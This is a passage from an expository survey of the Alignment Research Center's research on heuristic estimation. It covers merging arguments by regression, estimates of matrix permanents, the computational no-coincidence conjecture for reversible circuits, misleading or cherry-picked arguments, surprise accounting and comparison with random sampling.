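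The regression on 3CNF formulas was an estimator of this kind, accurate for every feature φᵢ over its family of formulas. It was easy to calculate because the features were uncorrelated. In general, regression needs the averages E[XᵢXⱼ], and Christiano and colleagues chose a test problem to find out how hard it can be to obtain them.

### Products of normal variables

Let Z₁, ..., Zₙ be jointly normal variables with mean 0 and known covariances. The problem is to estimate the mean of their product. This is one of the simplest estimation problems whose answer is intractable to compute. It isolates the main difficulty in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies, which is handling the multiplications.

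A pairing of the variables divides them into pairs so that each variable belongs to exactly one pair. Isserlis proved in 1918 that the mean of the product is a sum over all pairings, where each pairing contributes the product of its pairs' covariances. Four variables have three pairings. If σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on, then

mean of Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄ = σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃.

As a check, let all four variables be the same standard normal variable Z. Every covariance is then 1, so the sum is 3, which matches the mean of Z⁴. An odd number of variables has no pairings, so the mean of their product is 0. The number of pairings grows from 15 for six variables to 945 for ten and 654,729,075 for twenty. Computing the full sum is #P-hard.

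An argument in this setting adds up some of the pairings, and it can cover many of them without listing each one. For example, suppose 40 variables are divided into ten groups of four, with pairs allowed only within groups. Each group can be paired in three ways, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings of all 40 variables, but their sum can be written as a product of ten three-term sums. Christiano and colleagues allow any partial sum built by multiplying sums over separate groups of variables and adding sums that have no pairing in common.

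In this class of problems, the covariances between different variables are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and the variances are made large enough for those covariances to be possible. Each pairing's term then has mean 0 and variance 1. The terms of two different pairings are uncorrelated, because their product contains some covariance only once, and that covariance has mean 0. So every partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate, and the average product of two partial sums is the number of pairings they share.

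An example with four variables shows why the shared pairings matter. The true value is the sum of three terms, P + Q + R. Suppose that one argument gives P + Q and another gives Q + R, so both include Q.

| Merge | Result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Use one argument only | P + Q | 1 |
| Add the two | P + 2Q + R | 1 |
| Average the two | P/2 + Q + R/2 | 1/2 |
| Regression | 2P/3 + 4Q/3 + 2R/3 | 1/3 |

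Adding the arguments counts Q twice, while averaging them gives P and R only half their weight. Regression gives each argument a weight of 2/3, which is the best compromise, but finding this weight requires knowing that the arguments share exactly one pairing.

### Why exact merging is hard

Christiano and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard to count the pairings that two such partial sums share. They convert any 3CNF formula into two partial sums, T and U, that share exactly as many pairings as the formula has satisfying assignments.

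Each occurrence of a literal in the formula has four normal variables, two on the left and two on the right. The two ways to pair left with right, straight across or crossed over, represent the values 0 and 1 for the logical variable at that occurrence.

- T goes through the logical variables one at a time. For each, it allows either the 0 pattern at every place where the variable occurs or the 1 pattern at every place. T therefore contains one pairing for each assignment.
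- U goes through the clauses one at a time. For each, it allows the seven combinations of values that make the clause true, without checking whether other clauses use the same values.

A pairing in both T and U gives each logical variable a single value and makes every clause true, so it represents a satisfying assignment. The earlier formula, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₂ or x₄), has six literals, so the construction uses 24 normal variables. T contains 2⁴ = 16 pairings and U contains 7² = 49. They share 12 pairings, because 12 of the 16 assignments satisfy the formula.

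Both T and U are easy to write down and evaluate, but their regression weights are hard to compute, because anyone who had the weights could use them to recover the number of shared pairings. The regression merge is the only weighted sum of the two estimates that is accurate for both, so finding an accurate linear merge is #P-hard even for two arguments.

A merge could still take some other form, such as a product or a more elaborate algorithm, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can take any two such partial sums and produce a fast estimator that is 1-accurate, self-accurate and accurate for both. They also make a stronger conjecture about estimators whose arguments may include advice on how to merge them. Such advice seems necessary for every pair of arguments, and an argument cannot contain advice about every other argument. They have proved neither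 conjecture, so the theorem rules out exact regression but not exact accuracy.

### Approximate merging

Perhaps exact accuracy is too much to ask. Christiano and colleagues call f approximately X-accurate, with tolerance ε, if

(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε²·E[X²]·E[f²].

This means the best correction from adding a multiple of X is small compared with f itself. The definition has a loophole, because adding noise to the estimator can make the right-hand side large. Also requiring approximate self-accuracy closes the loophole, because a very noisy estimator fails that requirement.

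Regression with approximate correlations should then be good enough, but the obvious way to approximate them, averaging the products of the two estimates over random problems from D, does not work. The square of a product of 20 independent standard normal numbers has mean 1 and variance 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion. The mean comes mostly from rare, enormous values that a moderate sample will miss.

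Sampling pairings is better. Christiano and colleagues give an algorithm that draws random pairings from one partial sum and checks what fraction also belong to the other. It estimates the correlations from these fractions, then runs the regression. With high probability, the result is approximately accurate for every argument and approximately self-accurate.

The running time depends on how close the arguments are to being redundant, as measured by the smallest singular value of their correlation matrix, σ. This value is near 0 when some weighted combination of the arguments almost cancels out. For two arguments that cover equally many pairings, σ is 1 minus the fraction they share. The algorithm takes a number of samples proportional to 1/σ⁴. If two arguments each cover 59,049 pairings and share all but one, 1/σ⁴ is about 10¹⁹.

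With many arguments, redundancy can be spread across all of them without any two being alike, so a person can't always remove it by discarding a near-duplicate. The right weights may then be enormous and depend on small differences that random sampling rarely detects. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would probably remove the dependence on σ, but Christiano and colleagues believe that its estimates would not always be self-accurate. Whether a fast approximate merge always exists is an open question, and the Alignment Research Center says it isn't confident that the answer is no.

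### Three estimates of a permanent

The second test problem is the permanent of a matrix with n rows and n columns. The permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. There are n! such products, so the permanent is n! times their average. Three presumptions of independence give three estimates of it:

- The *row-sum estimate* takes one entry from each row but chooses the columns independently, so two entries may share a column. It equals n!/nⁿ times the product of the row totals.
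- The *column-sum estimate* does the same with rows and columns exchanged. It equals n!/nⁿ times the product of the column totals.
- The *matrix-sum estimate* chooses all n entries independently from the whole matrix. It equals n!/n²ⁿ times the *n*th power of the total of all entries.

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row totals are 3 and 7, so the row-sum estimate is 21/2 = 10.5. The column totals are 4 and 6, so the column-sum estimate is 24/2 = 12. The entries add up to 10, so the matrix-sum estimate is 10²/8 = 12.5.

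The row-sum estimate is also the average permanent of all matrices made by shuffling each row separately. In the example, the four shuffles have permanents 10, 11, 11 and 10, which average 10.5. The row-sum estimate is therefore the best estimate for someone who knows which numbers are in each row but not their order.

Christiano and colleagues use the class of matrices whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Over this class, the row-sum estimate is 1-accurate, self-accurate and accurate for the matrix-sum estimate, and so is the column-sum estimate. Here the correlations are easy to calculate, so regression has no computational obstacle. For 2 × 2 matrices, merging the row and column estimates gives each a weight of 2/3. Merging all three gives

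row sum + column sum − matrix sum + 1/2.

The table compares these merges on two matrices. Its last line combines the three estimates differently, multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the matrix-sum estimate.

| Estimate | Rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) | Rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 10 | 0 |
| Row sum | 10.5 | 0 |
| Column sum | 12 | 0 |
| Matrix sum | 12.5 | 2 |
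| Regression on row and column | 15 | 0 |
| Regression on all three | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| Row × column ÷ matrix sum | 10.08 | 0 |

The value of 15 is strange because it is higher than both of the estimates it combines. Permanents in this class average 0, so a positive row-sum estimate is evidence that the permanent is positive, and a positive column-sum estimate is partly independent evidence of this. Regression adds the two. This reduces the average squared error over the class from 1 to 2/3, and including the matrix sum reduces it further to 1/2. But it works badly for matrices whose entries are all positive, which are unusual in this class.

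### Negative estimates for non-negative matrices

The regression on all three estimates gives an impossible value, −1.5, for the second matrix. The row, column and matrix-sum estimates all reflect the overall size of the entries. Adding the row and column estimates counts that size twice, so the regression subtracts the matrix-sum estimate. When a matrix has a row and a column of zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0, and little remains except the subtracted term.

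Christiano and colleagues object that there seems to be no good way to correct a poor first estimate, not that the first estimate is poor. Ideally, an argument would keep the estimate at or above 0 for every non-negative matrix, while the estimator stayed self-accurate and accurate for all three estimates. An estimator might achieve this by returning a fixed number for every non-negative matrix and adjusting the regression weights for the others so that the averages are still correct. But, like the patch for iterated estimation, this would formally meet the requirement while defeating its purpose, because the estimator would ignore all three arguments in exactly the cases where someone had pointed out a problem.

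The formula in the last line of the table avoids negative values without any patch, and Christiano and colleagues consider it a natural merge for non-negative matrices. It starts from the matrix-sum estimate, 12.5. Requiring the entries to come from different rows lowers this to 10.5, a factor of 0.84. Requiring different columns lowers it to 12, a factor of 0.96. If the two corrections are independent, the merged estimate is 12.5 × 0.84 × 0.96 = 10.08.

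This estimate isn't accurate in the defined sense. It is undefined when the matrix sum is 0, which can happen when entries may be negative, so consider instead the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices with entries 0 and 1. (For the matrix of zeros, take the estimate to be 0.)

| Matrices | How many | Permanent | Row × column ÷ matrix sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1s on a diagonal | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three 1s | 4 | 1 | 0.89 |
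| Four 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All others | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The estimate is too low on average, so it is not 1-accurate. This is partly because the matrix-sum estimate can choose the same entry twice. Christiano and colleagues also try choosing n different entries, which raises the average to 0.47 but still doesn't make the estimator self-accurate. They suggest a general reason for the failure, which is that the merge multiplies corrections, whereas accuracy depends on what one could gain by adding something.

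How much this counts against accuracy is debatable. Over these sixteen matrices, the multiplicative merge has an average squared error of 0.034, about half that of the row-sum estimate, which is both 1-accurate and self-accurate. So requiring accuracy can rule out the better of two estimators. But a regression on all three estimates, fitted to the same sixteen matrices, has an average squared error of 0.015, and its estimates never go below 0. The multiplicative merge has the advantage mainly when nobody knows which class a matrix comes from.

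The multiplicative merge also conflicts with linearity. The permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) equals the sum of the permanents of two other matrices, one with rows (1, 0) and (3, 4) and one with rows (0, 2) and (3, 4). The formula gives 10.08 for the first matrix, but 3.5 and 6.22 for the other two, which add up to 9.72. An estimator given a proof of this identity could not use the formula for all three matrices without violating either linearity or respect for proofs. The row-sum estimates do add up correctly, since 3.5 + 7 = 10.5. If this merge is evidence against accuracy, it is also evidence against linearity and respect for proofs, which Christiano and colleagues want to keep.

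### Which class of problems?

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the greatest limitation of accuracy is the seemingly arbitrary choice of D. This choice can change the estimate considerably even when the matrix and the two arguments stay the same. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the regression merge of the row and column estimates is 15 if the entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, as before. If the mean is 2.5 instead, the merge is 11.2.

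Most expressions that people want to estimate are not drawn from any distribution. The number of twin primes below a million belongs to the class of twin-prime counts below various limits, the class of counts of prime pairs with various gaps, and many others. An estimator's errors may average to zero over one of these classes but not another. Philosophers of probability call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. It is especially awkward for an estimator because G is supposed to get all its information about an expression from Π, which contains no information about a distribution.

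Large errors can also go undetected, because accuracy constrains only averages over the class. In the example of 2c₁ + 3c₂, the estimator 3c₂ is 1-accurate even though it is wrong on almost every expression. Adding c₁ to the set of predictors reveals these errors, but then someone has to choose the predictors as well as the class. Including every fast predictor, as some work on learning from mathematical experience does, would avoid that choice but make the requirement much harder to meet.

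One defence of accuracy is that the other approaches also depend on assumptions that are not in Π. An initial estimate of 4.5 for an unknown digit treats the ten digits as equally likely, and Cramér's model treats the primes as a random set. Stating a distribution at least lets others inspect the assumption. Accuracy also has a definite meaning that anyone can test without knowing G's code, unlike iterated estimation and error orthogonality. The computational obstacle is less damaging than it first appears, because the proven result covers only exact linear merges, and a fast estimator that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs cannot satisfy 0-1 boundedness either.

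Christiano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They accept that a background distribution may be useful as a crutch, but they want an account of estimation that doesn't need one. Their conclusion seems right for a general estimator, given what G is for. It is less convincing for a narrower estimator built for a class of problems that someone has a reason to choose, because accuracy remains a sensible test there.

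Later research has used such classes. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for problems that include random permanents and random 3CNF formulas, and compares them with random sampling. awestover writes in *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* that the Center is also interested in trained systems and in worst-case problems that come with an optimised string of advice. In the worst-case setting, an estimator has to do well on every formula, which removes the need to choose a distribution but requires finding good advice for each formula.

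## What must arguments be able to express, and when do they mislead?

An estimator can take account only of reasoning that someone can write down for it. To respect proofs, its language of arguments must include a counterpart for every proof in the chosen proof system. But a language that contained only proofs would leave out much of what convinces mathematicians. For example, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote on the website Edge that he believed reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. Reversing 131072, for instance, gives 270131, which is not a power of five. The digits of a large power of two seem random, so a match would be an accident, and such accidents become rapidly less likely as the numbers grow. Dyson also thought that nobody could prove the claim, because a proof would have to use some regularity in the digits.

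Christiano and colleagues suspect that truths of this kind are very common. For example, a complicated function f might give each whole number the value 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern, and the claim might be that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin tosses, the chance that the claim fails at N = 101 is below one in 10^28, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. A proof would need f to have some special structure, and it may have none. They think proofs have worked so well in mathematics partly because mathematicians choose subjects, such as the primes, that have the necessary structure.

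### What an argument can contain

An argument can show how quantities are related, as well as prove statements. Suppose an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when ten of its gates all output 1, and that each of those ten does so half the time. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should then be about 1/1,024. If another argument shows that two of the ten gates almost always agree, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

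An argument can also specify which correlations are worth tracking. Christiano and his co-authors imagine a frictionless pool table with 15 balls, which start at random places in the left half and move at one metre per second in random directions. They ask how likely it is that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds. Sixty numbers describe the state of the table, and tracking a probability distribution over all of them is infeasible. If an argument lists only the relation between each ball's position and its own velocity, the estimator treats different balls as independent and tracks a distribution over just four numbers. Each ball soon has almost exactly a 50 per cent chance of being in the left half, so the estimated probability that most of them are there is also about 50 per cent.

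The list of correlations omits the case where all the balls happen to move almost parallel to the dividing line, so that they stay on their own side and may never collide. The chance of this lasting for t seconds is on the order of 1/t^15. The bias towards the left that the estimator predicts shrinks faster, at an exponential rate, so over long times the omitted case accounts for most of the true bias. The list contains no false statement, so nobody could have rejected it the way they would reject a faulty proof.

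A partial computation settles some terms of a large sum and leaves the rest at their defaults. Arguments should also be able to express facts that settle many terms at once. Suppose ten towns are joined by one-way roads, each with a numerical weight, and the weight of a round trip is the product of its roads' weights. The problem is to add up the weights of all round trips that visit every town once. There are 9! = 362,880 candidate trips. If the default weight for a trip is 2, the estimate for the total is 725,760, and calculating that one particular trip has weight 36 raises it by 34. If one town has no road leading out of it, no round trip can be completed, and noting this lowers the estimate to 0 immediately. If arguments could express only calculations of single trips, it would take all 362,880 of them to reach the same conclusion.

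### A test for accepting informal arguments

The 2022 paper also proposes a way to check whether an estimator and its language can handle the arguments that mathematicians find convincing. The test starts with a quantity X, an informal argument about it, and the value μ that the argument supports. For example, X might be the number of twin primes below 2^256, and μ the usual corrected estimate. The estimator accepts the informal argument if

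there is a formal argument π such that, for every Π that contains π, G(X | Π) ≈ μ.

Writing π may take a lot of work, but it should be straightforward for someone who understands the informal version. How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on how far additional valid arguments could reasonably move it.

The condition covers every Π that contains π because a good estimator should also be robust to spurious arguments. Nobody knows how to define a spurious argument, so Christiano and colleagues choose examples where a large revision would astonish experts. If some Π moves the estimate for twin primes far from μ, the new estimate probably rests on a spurious argument, because otherwise Π would contain a major discovery in number theory.

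A designer could pass the test on any fixed list of examples by writing the answers into the estimator. One way to prevent this is to test on examples the designer has not seen, and the paper describes a plan to keep a large private set of them. Another is to accept only very simple estimators, which have no room for a table of answers.

Their survey of 105 Wikipedia pages suggested that over 75 per cent of the open conjectures in number theory have a convincing heuristic argument. Cramér's random model justifies about 30 per cent of the conjectures, and the kind of counting used for Fermat's last theorem justifies about 6 per cent. That leaves roughly 40 per cent that need arguments of their own, so building a few standard models into an estimator would not be enough. The conjectures without a convincing argument were mainly non-elementary or had arguments that require expertise to assess,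 and they guessed that a specialist could exceed 90 per cent. These figures are rough, because they come from a random sample of the pages and the people proposing the idea judged the arguments themselves.

### Does every truth have an argument?

Ideally, every true statement would have some argument in its favour. Christiano and his co-authors conjecture a weak version of this, which is that some reasonable deductive estimator is *sound*. An estimator is sound if no true statement is *heuristically implausible*. A statement is heuristically implausible if an opponent can choose arguments that push its estimated probability as close to 0 as they like and keep it there whatever arguments a defender then adds.

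Suppose a property holds for every whole number and a program can check it for each one. Under the presumption of independence, the claim that the property always holds gets probability 0 unless the estimated probability for n approaches 1 quickly enough as n grows. Soundness therefore requires the defender to have an argument that makes the property nearly certain for large n. So if a sound deductive estimator exists, no general law of this kind is true purely by luck.

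Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons. An estimator that never gives a statement probability 0 without a disproof is sound automatically. So is one that follows whichever argument is longest, because the defender can always write a longer one. A stricter version of soundness requires that the defender can raise the probability of any true k-bit statement above ε·2^−k, for some small fixed ε. Requiring much more would be unreasonable, because exactly one of the 2^k possible statements about the first k digits of an unpredictable binary number is true, and an estimator can give each only about 2^−k.

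Completeness goes further and requires the estimator to become confident of every truth. The strictest form requires every true statement to have arguments that bring its estimate arbitrarily close to 1 and keep it there no matter what further arguments anyone adds. No estimator can achieve this. Let S be a sentence that is true exactly when no arguments secure S in this way. If some arguments did secure S, then S would be false and its negation true, but no arguments could then secure the negation. If no arguments secure S, then S is true, but the estimator never becomes permanently confident of it.

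Christiano and colleagues also claim to rule out a looser form, in which the defender can always bring the estimate back towards 1 but the opponent may lower it again. Their short proof doesn't account for estimates that swing back and forth forever. An estimator that follows the longest argument has this looser property for every statement, so the property is achievable, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

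The evidence for soundness is that mathematicians usually find reasons for the unexplained patterns they notice. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Of the primes below 100, 13 leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Many decades later, mathematicians recognised a heuristic explanation. The two remainders should be equally common among primes and prime powers together, but the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

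The problem of round trips is a smaller example. One promising estimate did worse than the crudest guess on networks where a few roads had very large weights. The researchers looked for a relation they had overlooked and found that their method often picked the same heavy road twice, which violated two conditions they had treated as independent. Correcting for this usually improved the estimate greatly.

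The best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong axiom systems such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs in ZFC, so if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly does. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the defender needs an argument short of a proof. One possible argument is that ZFC proves the consistency of any finite selection of its axioms. Without a working estimator, it is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves.

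### The no-coincidence principle

Gowers (2023) reaches a similar view in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* by examining how mathematicians form their beliefs. His no-coincidence principle is that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

Gowers applies it to the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in π as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has even proved that the digits don't eventually become all 0s and 1s. But a bias would be an outrageous coincidence, so it would need a reason, and almost all the reasons Gowers can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Calculations to 62.8 trillion digits show no bias. On his account, saying that π is probably normal is a judgement about whether a certain kind of argument exists.

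Such judgements can go wrong. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Someone who had not calculated it would reasonably have bet against this. It is so close because it has a natural expansion that begins with the whole number 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are extremely small.

The principle has no proof. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls it an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. The philosopher Marc Lange argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that facts are coincidental when they have no common explanation, which leaves room for real coincidences that are not outrageous. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses complexity theory to argue that it is surprising for mathematical truths to have good reasons at all. Many may have only enormously long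 proofs, which hardly count as reasons. Heuristic arguments might be short in these cases, but no one has shown that they are.

Gowers limits the principle to natural statements, because one can always find something improbable by defining a peculiar enough property. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, prefers counting bits to relying on mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten will happen by chance and need no explanation. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than this count predicts.

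### A version about circuits

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into an exact conjecture in 2025. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so one can work out the circuit's input from its output. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

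A random circuit would have property P only by an extreme coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs are random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is about 10^−445. Yet some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

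The conjecture is that there exists one polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C that has property P, there exists a π of length at most polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

V resembles a proof verifier but is allowed to make mistakes. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n bits without using the first n. The first n bits make no difference, so only 2^n distinct cases matter, and the chance that none is a match is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V should accept an argument based on the untouched bits, even though many such circuits lack property P.

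The Center reached this statement after earlier versions failed. Its first attempt used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But V could check for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on nearly every input, so there was no coincidence to explain. An analogous principle about counting triangles in random graphs was true, but for an uninteresting reason.

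### What would refute the conjecture?

To refute it, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time V that rejects 99 per cent of random circuits misses circuits with property P, whatever the polynomial bound on the advice. A single inexplicable circuit would not be enough, because a designer could build that circuit into V as an exception.

A proof of this would also settle the open question of whether NP = coNP. Given any Boolean circuit D with n inputs, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them all unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V never made mistakes, a short string could therefore certify that a circuit never outputs 1. NP would then equal coNP, meaning that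 "no" answers to NP problems would have short certificates, as "yes" answers do.

Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP. The conjecture requires less than NP = coNP, because V may wrongly accept some circuits. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would follow, as long as fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have property P. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which nobody knows how to do.

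A refutation based on an unproven assumption is easier to imagine. Suppose someone could generate circuits that have property P but no fast algorithm could distinguish them from random ones, even with advice. Any V that accepted all of these circuits would also accept too many random ones. Ordinary encryption would not be enough, because π could contain the key.

Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist, noticed a simpler way for the conjecture to fail. V must accept every circuit with property P, so if more than 1 per cent of random circuits had the property, V could not meet the second condition. He asked whether the 99 per cent should refer only to circuits without the property. Hilton accepts either reading, because he thinks property P is almost certainly very rare. If it were common, it would not be an outrageous coincidence, and Hilton would abandon the conjecture.

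De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption he considers plausible, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, with 99 per cent replaced by figures closer to 100. But there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a small enough error rate means no errors at all, and a fast V with no errors would again require NP = coNP.

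A related theorem gives limited support to the idea that random circuits lack structure. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that, for L up to roughly 2^n, a random reversible circuit with L gates on n bits usually has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates. However, the Alignment Research Center suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, or n³ gates, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that size. Even for longer circuits, the theorem shows only that they are hard to shorten, not that V would reject them.

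The personal notes *refuting NCP* are more sceptical. Their writer expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems, for dull reasons, but not in general. According to a later remark, the versions attacked in the notes "don't count", so the notes don't refute the published conjecture, which remains open. The Center suspects that the conjecture is unprovable if true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

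### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

Even if every truth has a good argument, the arguments an estimator happens to receive may lead it away from the truth. In the example of the twenty digits, a correct proof moved the estimate in the wrong direction. A smaller sum shows why no rule can prevent this. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1. If we know nothing else about them, the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1.

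| B | C | True sum | Error before the proof | Error after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof reduces the error in three cases out of four and lowers the average squared error from 3 to 2. But if B and C are both −1, it doubles the error. An estimator could avoid this only by leaving its estimate of the total at 0. The estimate of A is now 1, so by linearity the estimator would have to lower its estimates of B or C from 0, and nothing in the proof justifies that. Christiano and colleagues therefore leave steady improvement out of their list of requirements.

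### Arguments chosen to mislead

A person who wants to mislead the estimator can do far more damage. A sum of a million unrelated terms, each +1 or −1, is typically within a thousand or two of 0. Someone who calculates only the terms that equal +1 can push the estimate to about 500,000. Every calculation is correct, and an estimator that treats the other terms as unrelated has no basis for lowering its estimates of them.

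The estimate settles down here once all million terms are in, but with infinitely many terms it may never settle. Let X be the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over all positive whole numbers x, where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no pattern. If we treat the signs as random, X has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it is almost certainly finite and fairly small. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the sizes of the negative terms. One person can bring the estimate to about 10 by supplying the 210 or so positive terms among the first 420, another can bring it down again with negative terms, and they can alternate like this forever.

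Hearing both sides can still mislead, because debate can favour the side whose evidence comes in larger pieces. Suppose that f(x) is now 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so that its average is still 0. Two debaters take turns, and each argument calculates one term, f(x)/x^(2/3). The debater who wants a high estimate always picks a term where f(x) is 2, and the other picks one where f(x) is −1. The 2s are rarer, so the first debater must move on to larger x sooner, but this only partly cancels the advantage. The estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million, and it keeps growing without limit.

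Proving bounds on the quantity doesn't help either. Suppose f(x) = ±1 in the earlier sum, and let X be the limit of its running totals after each is clipped to [−1, 1]. X provably lies between −1 and 1. But roughly 150,000 well-chosen terms can bring the known part of the sum to −100, and the unknown part is very unlikely to offset this, so the estimate of X falls almost to −1. A larger set of positive terms then brings it almost to 1, and the estimate can keep swinging this way forever while remaining consistent with every proof.

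In all these cases, the estimator does not know how the arguments were chosen. A Bayesian who knew that an advocate had picked the most favourable terms would discount them, and would also learn from the advocate's failure to find stronger ones. Christiano and his co-authors conclude that an estimate is a reasonable belief only if nobody selected the arguments for their effect. They hope that the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities. If the terms above were f(x)/x² instead, all the terms after the first 1,000 could together move the estimate by less than 0.001. But Christiano and his co-authors do not know how to define good behaviour in general.

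The acceptance test depends on this hope, since it requires an estimate to stay near μ whatever arguments anyone adds. Taken literally, the test fails even for twin primes. Proving that a particular x starts a twin prime pair raises its probability from a small default to 1. Supplying proofs for all 8,169 pairs below one million, and nothing about the other numbers, would raise an estimate of 8,250 to about 16,300. Below 2^256, this would take more than 10^72 pairs, so the test is reasonable only if it limits Π to arguments that somebody could write down.

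### Charging for surprise

An argument can also be correct, complete and unilluminating. Checking all 2^n inputs proves that a circuit always outputs 1, but it leaves the mystery of why every check came out the same way. The Alignment Research Center proposed a method called surprise accounting to measure how much an argument explains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

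Both parts are in bits, where an event of probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits. The explanation's part is the number of times it works out by chance, which is related to its length.

In the Center's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has a top half and a bottom half that take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random but outputs 1 for all 256 combinations of input values.

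| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has a 1/2 chance of being 1. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, one for each pair of matching positions, and removes only slightly more than that. But once the explanation includes the seven pairs of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half computes the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always 1 and the final OR gate always outputs 1.

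This explanation is probably the best available. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then fixed 22 choices by copying its negation into the bottom half and one more by choosing OR for the final gate. If an explanation uses as many bits as someone used to produce the effect, we have no reason to expect one that uses fewer.

The number of bits depends on what counts as a random circuit. Noticing the final OR adds one bit because the only alternative considered is AND. It would add four if the gate could have been any of the 16 operations on two bits. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the accounting is often "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

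Surprise accounting also does little to guard against selected arguments. Showing that 500 hand-picked terms equal +1 has a surprise of 500 bits, but so does working out the first 500 terms in order, because each result had a 1/2 chance either way. The proof that A = 1 has a surprise of only one bit, and it still misleads when B and C are both −1. The method also scores explanations of a known fact, whereas someone still estimating a sum has no known total to explain. An earlier proposal by Christiano and colleagues made soundness depend on argument length, allowing the defender a longer argument, or a lower final probability, when the opponent's argument is long. They doubted that even this fully dealt with cherry-picking.

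## Must an estimator do as well as random sampling?

None of the requirements so far limits how large an estimator's errors may be for a given amount of computing. Even accuracy only requires the errors to average to zero over a class of problems, so individual errors can still be huge. Two accounts from the Alignment Research Center, the 2025 progress report *Competing with sampling* and a post on expectations of random products, describe a more practical requirement, that an estimate made from structure should be at least as accurate as one that random sampling could produce in the same time. In the progress report, Eric Neyman writes that the Center previously had no benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough.

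### What sampling achieves

With N random inputs, the typical error of a sample average is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the program's output across inputs. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A circuit that outputs 1 half the time has σ = 0.5, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005. The error is the same whether the circuit has 20 input bits or 300, which makes sampling hard to beat.

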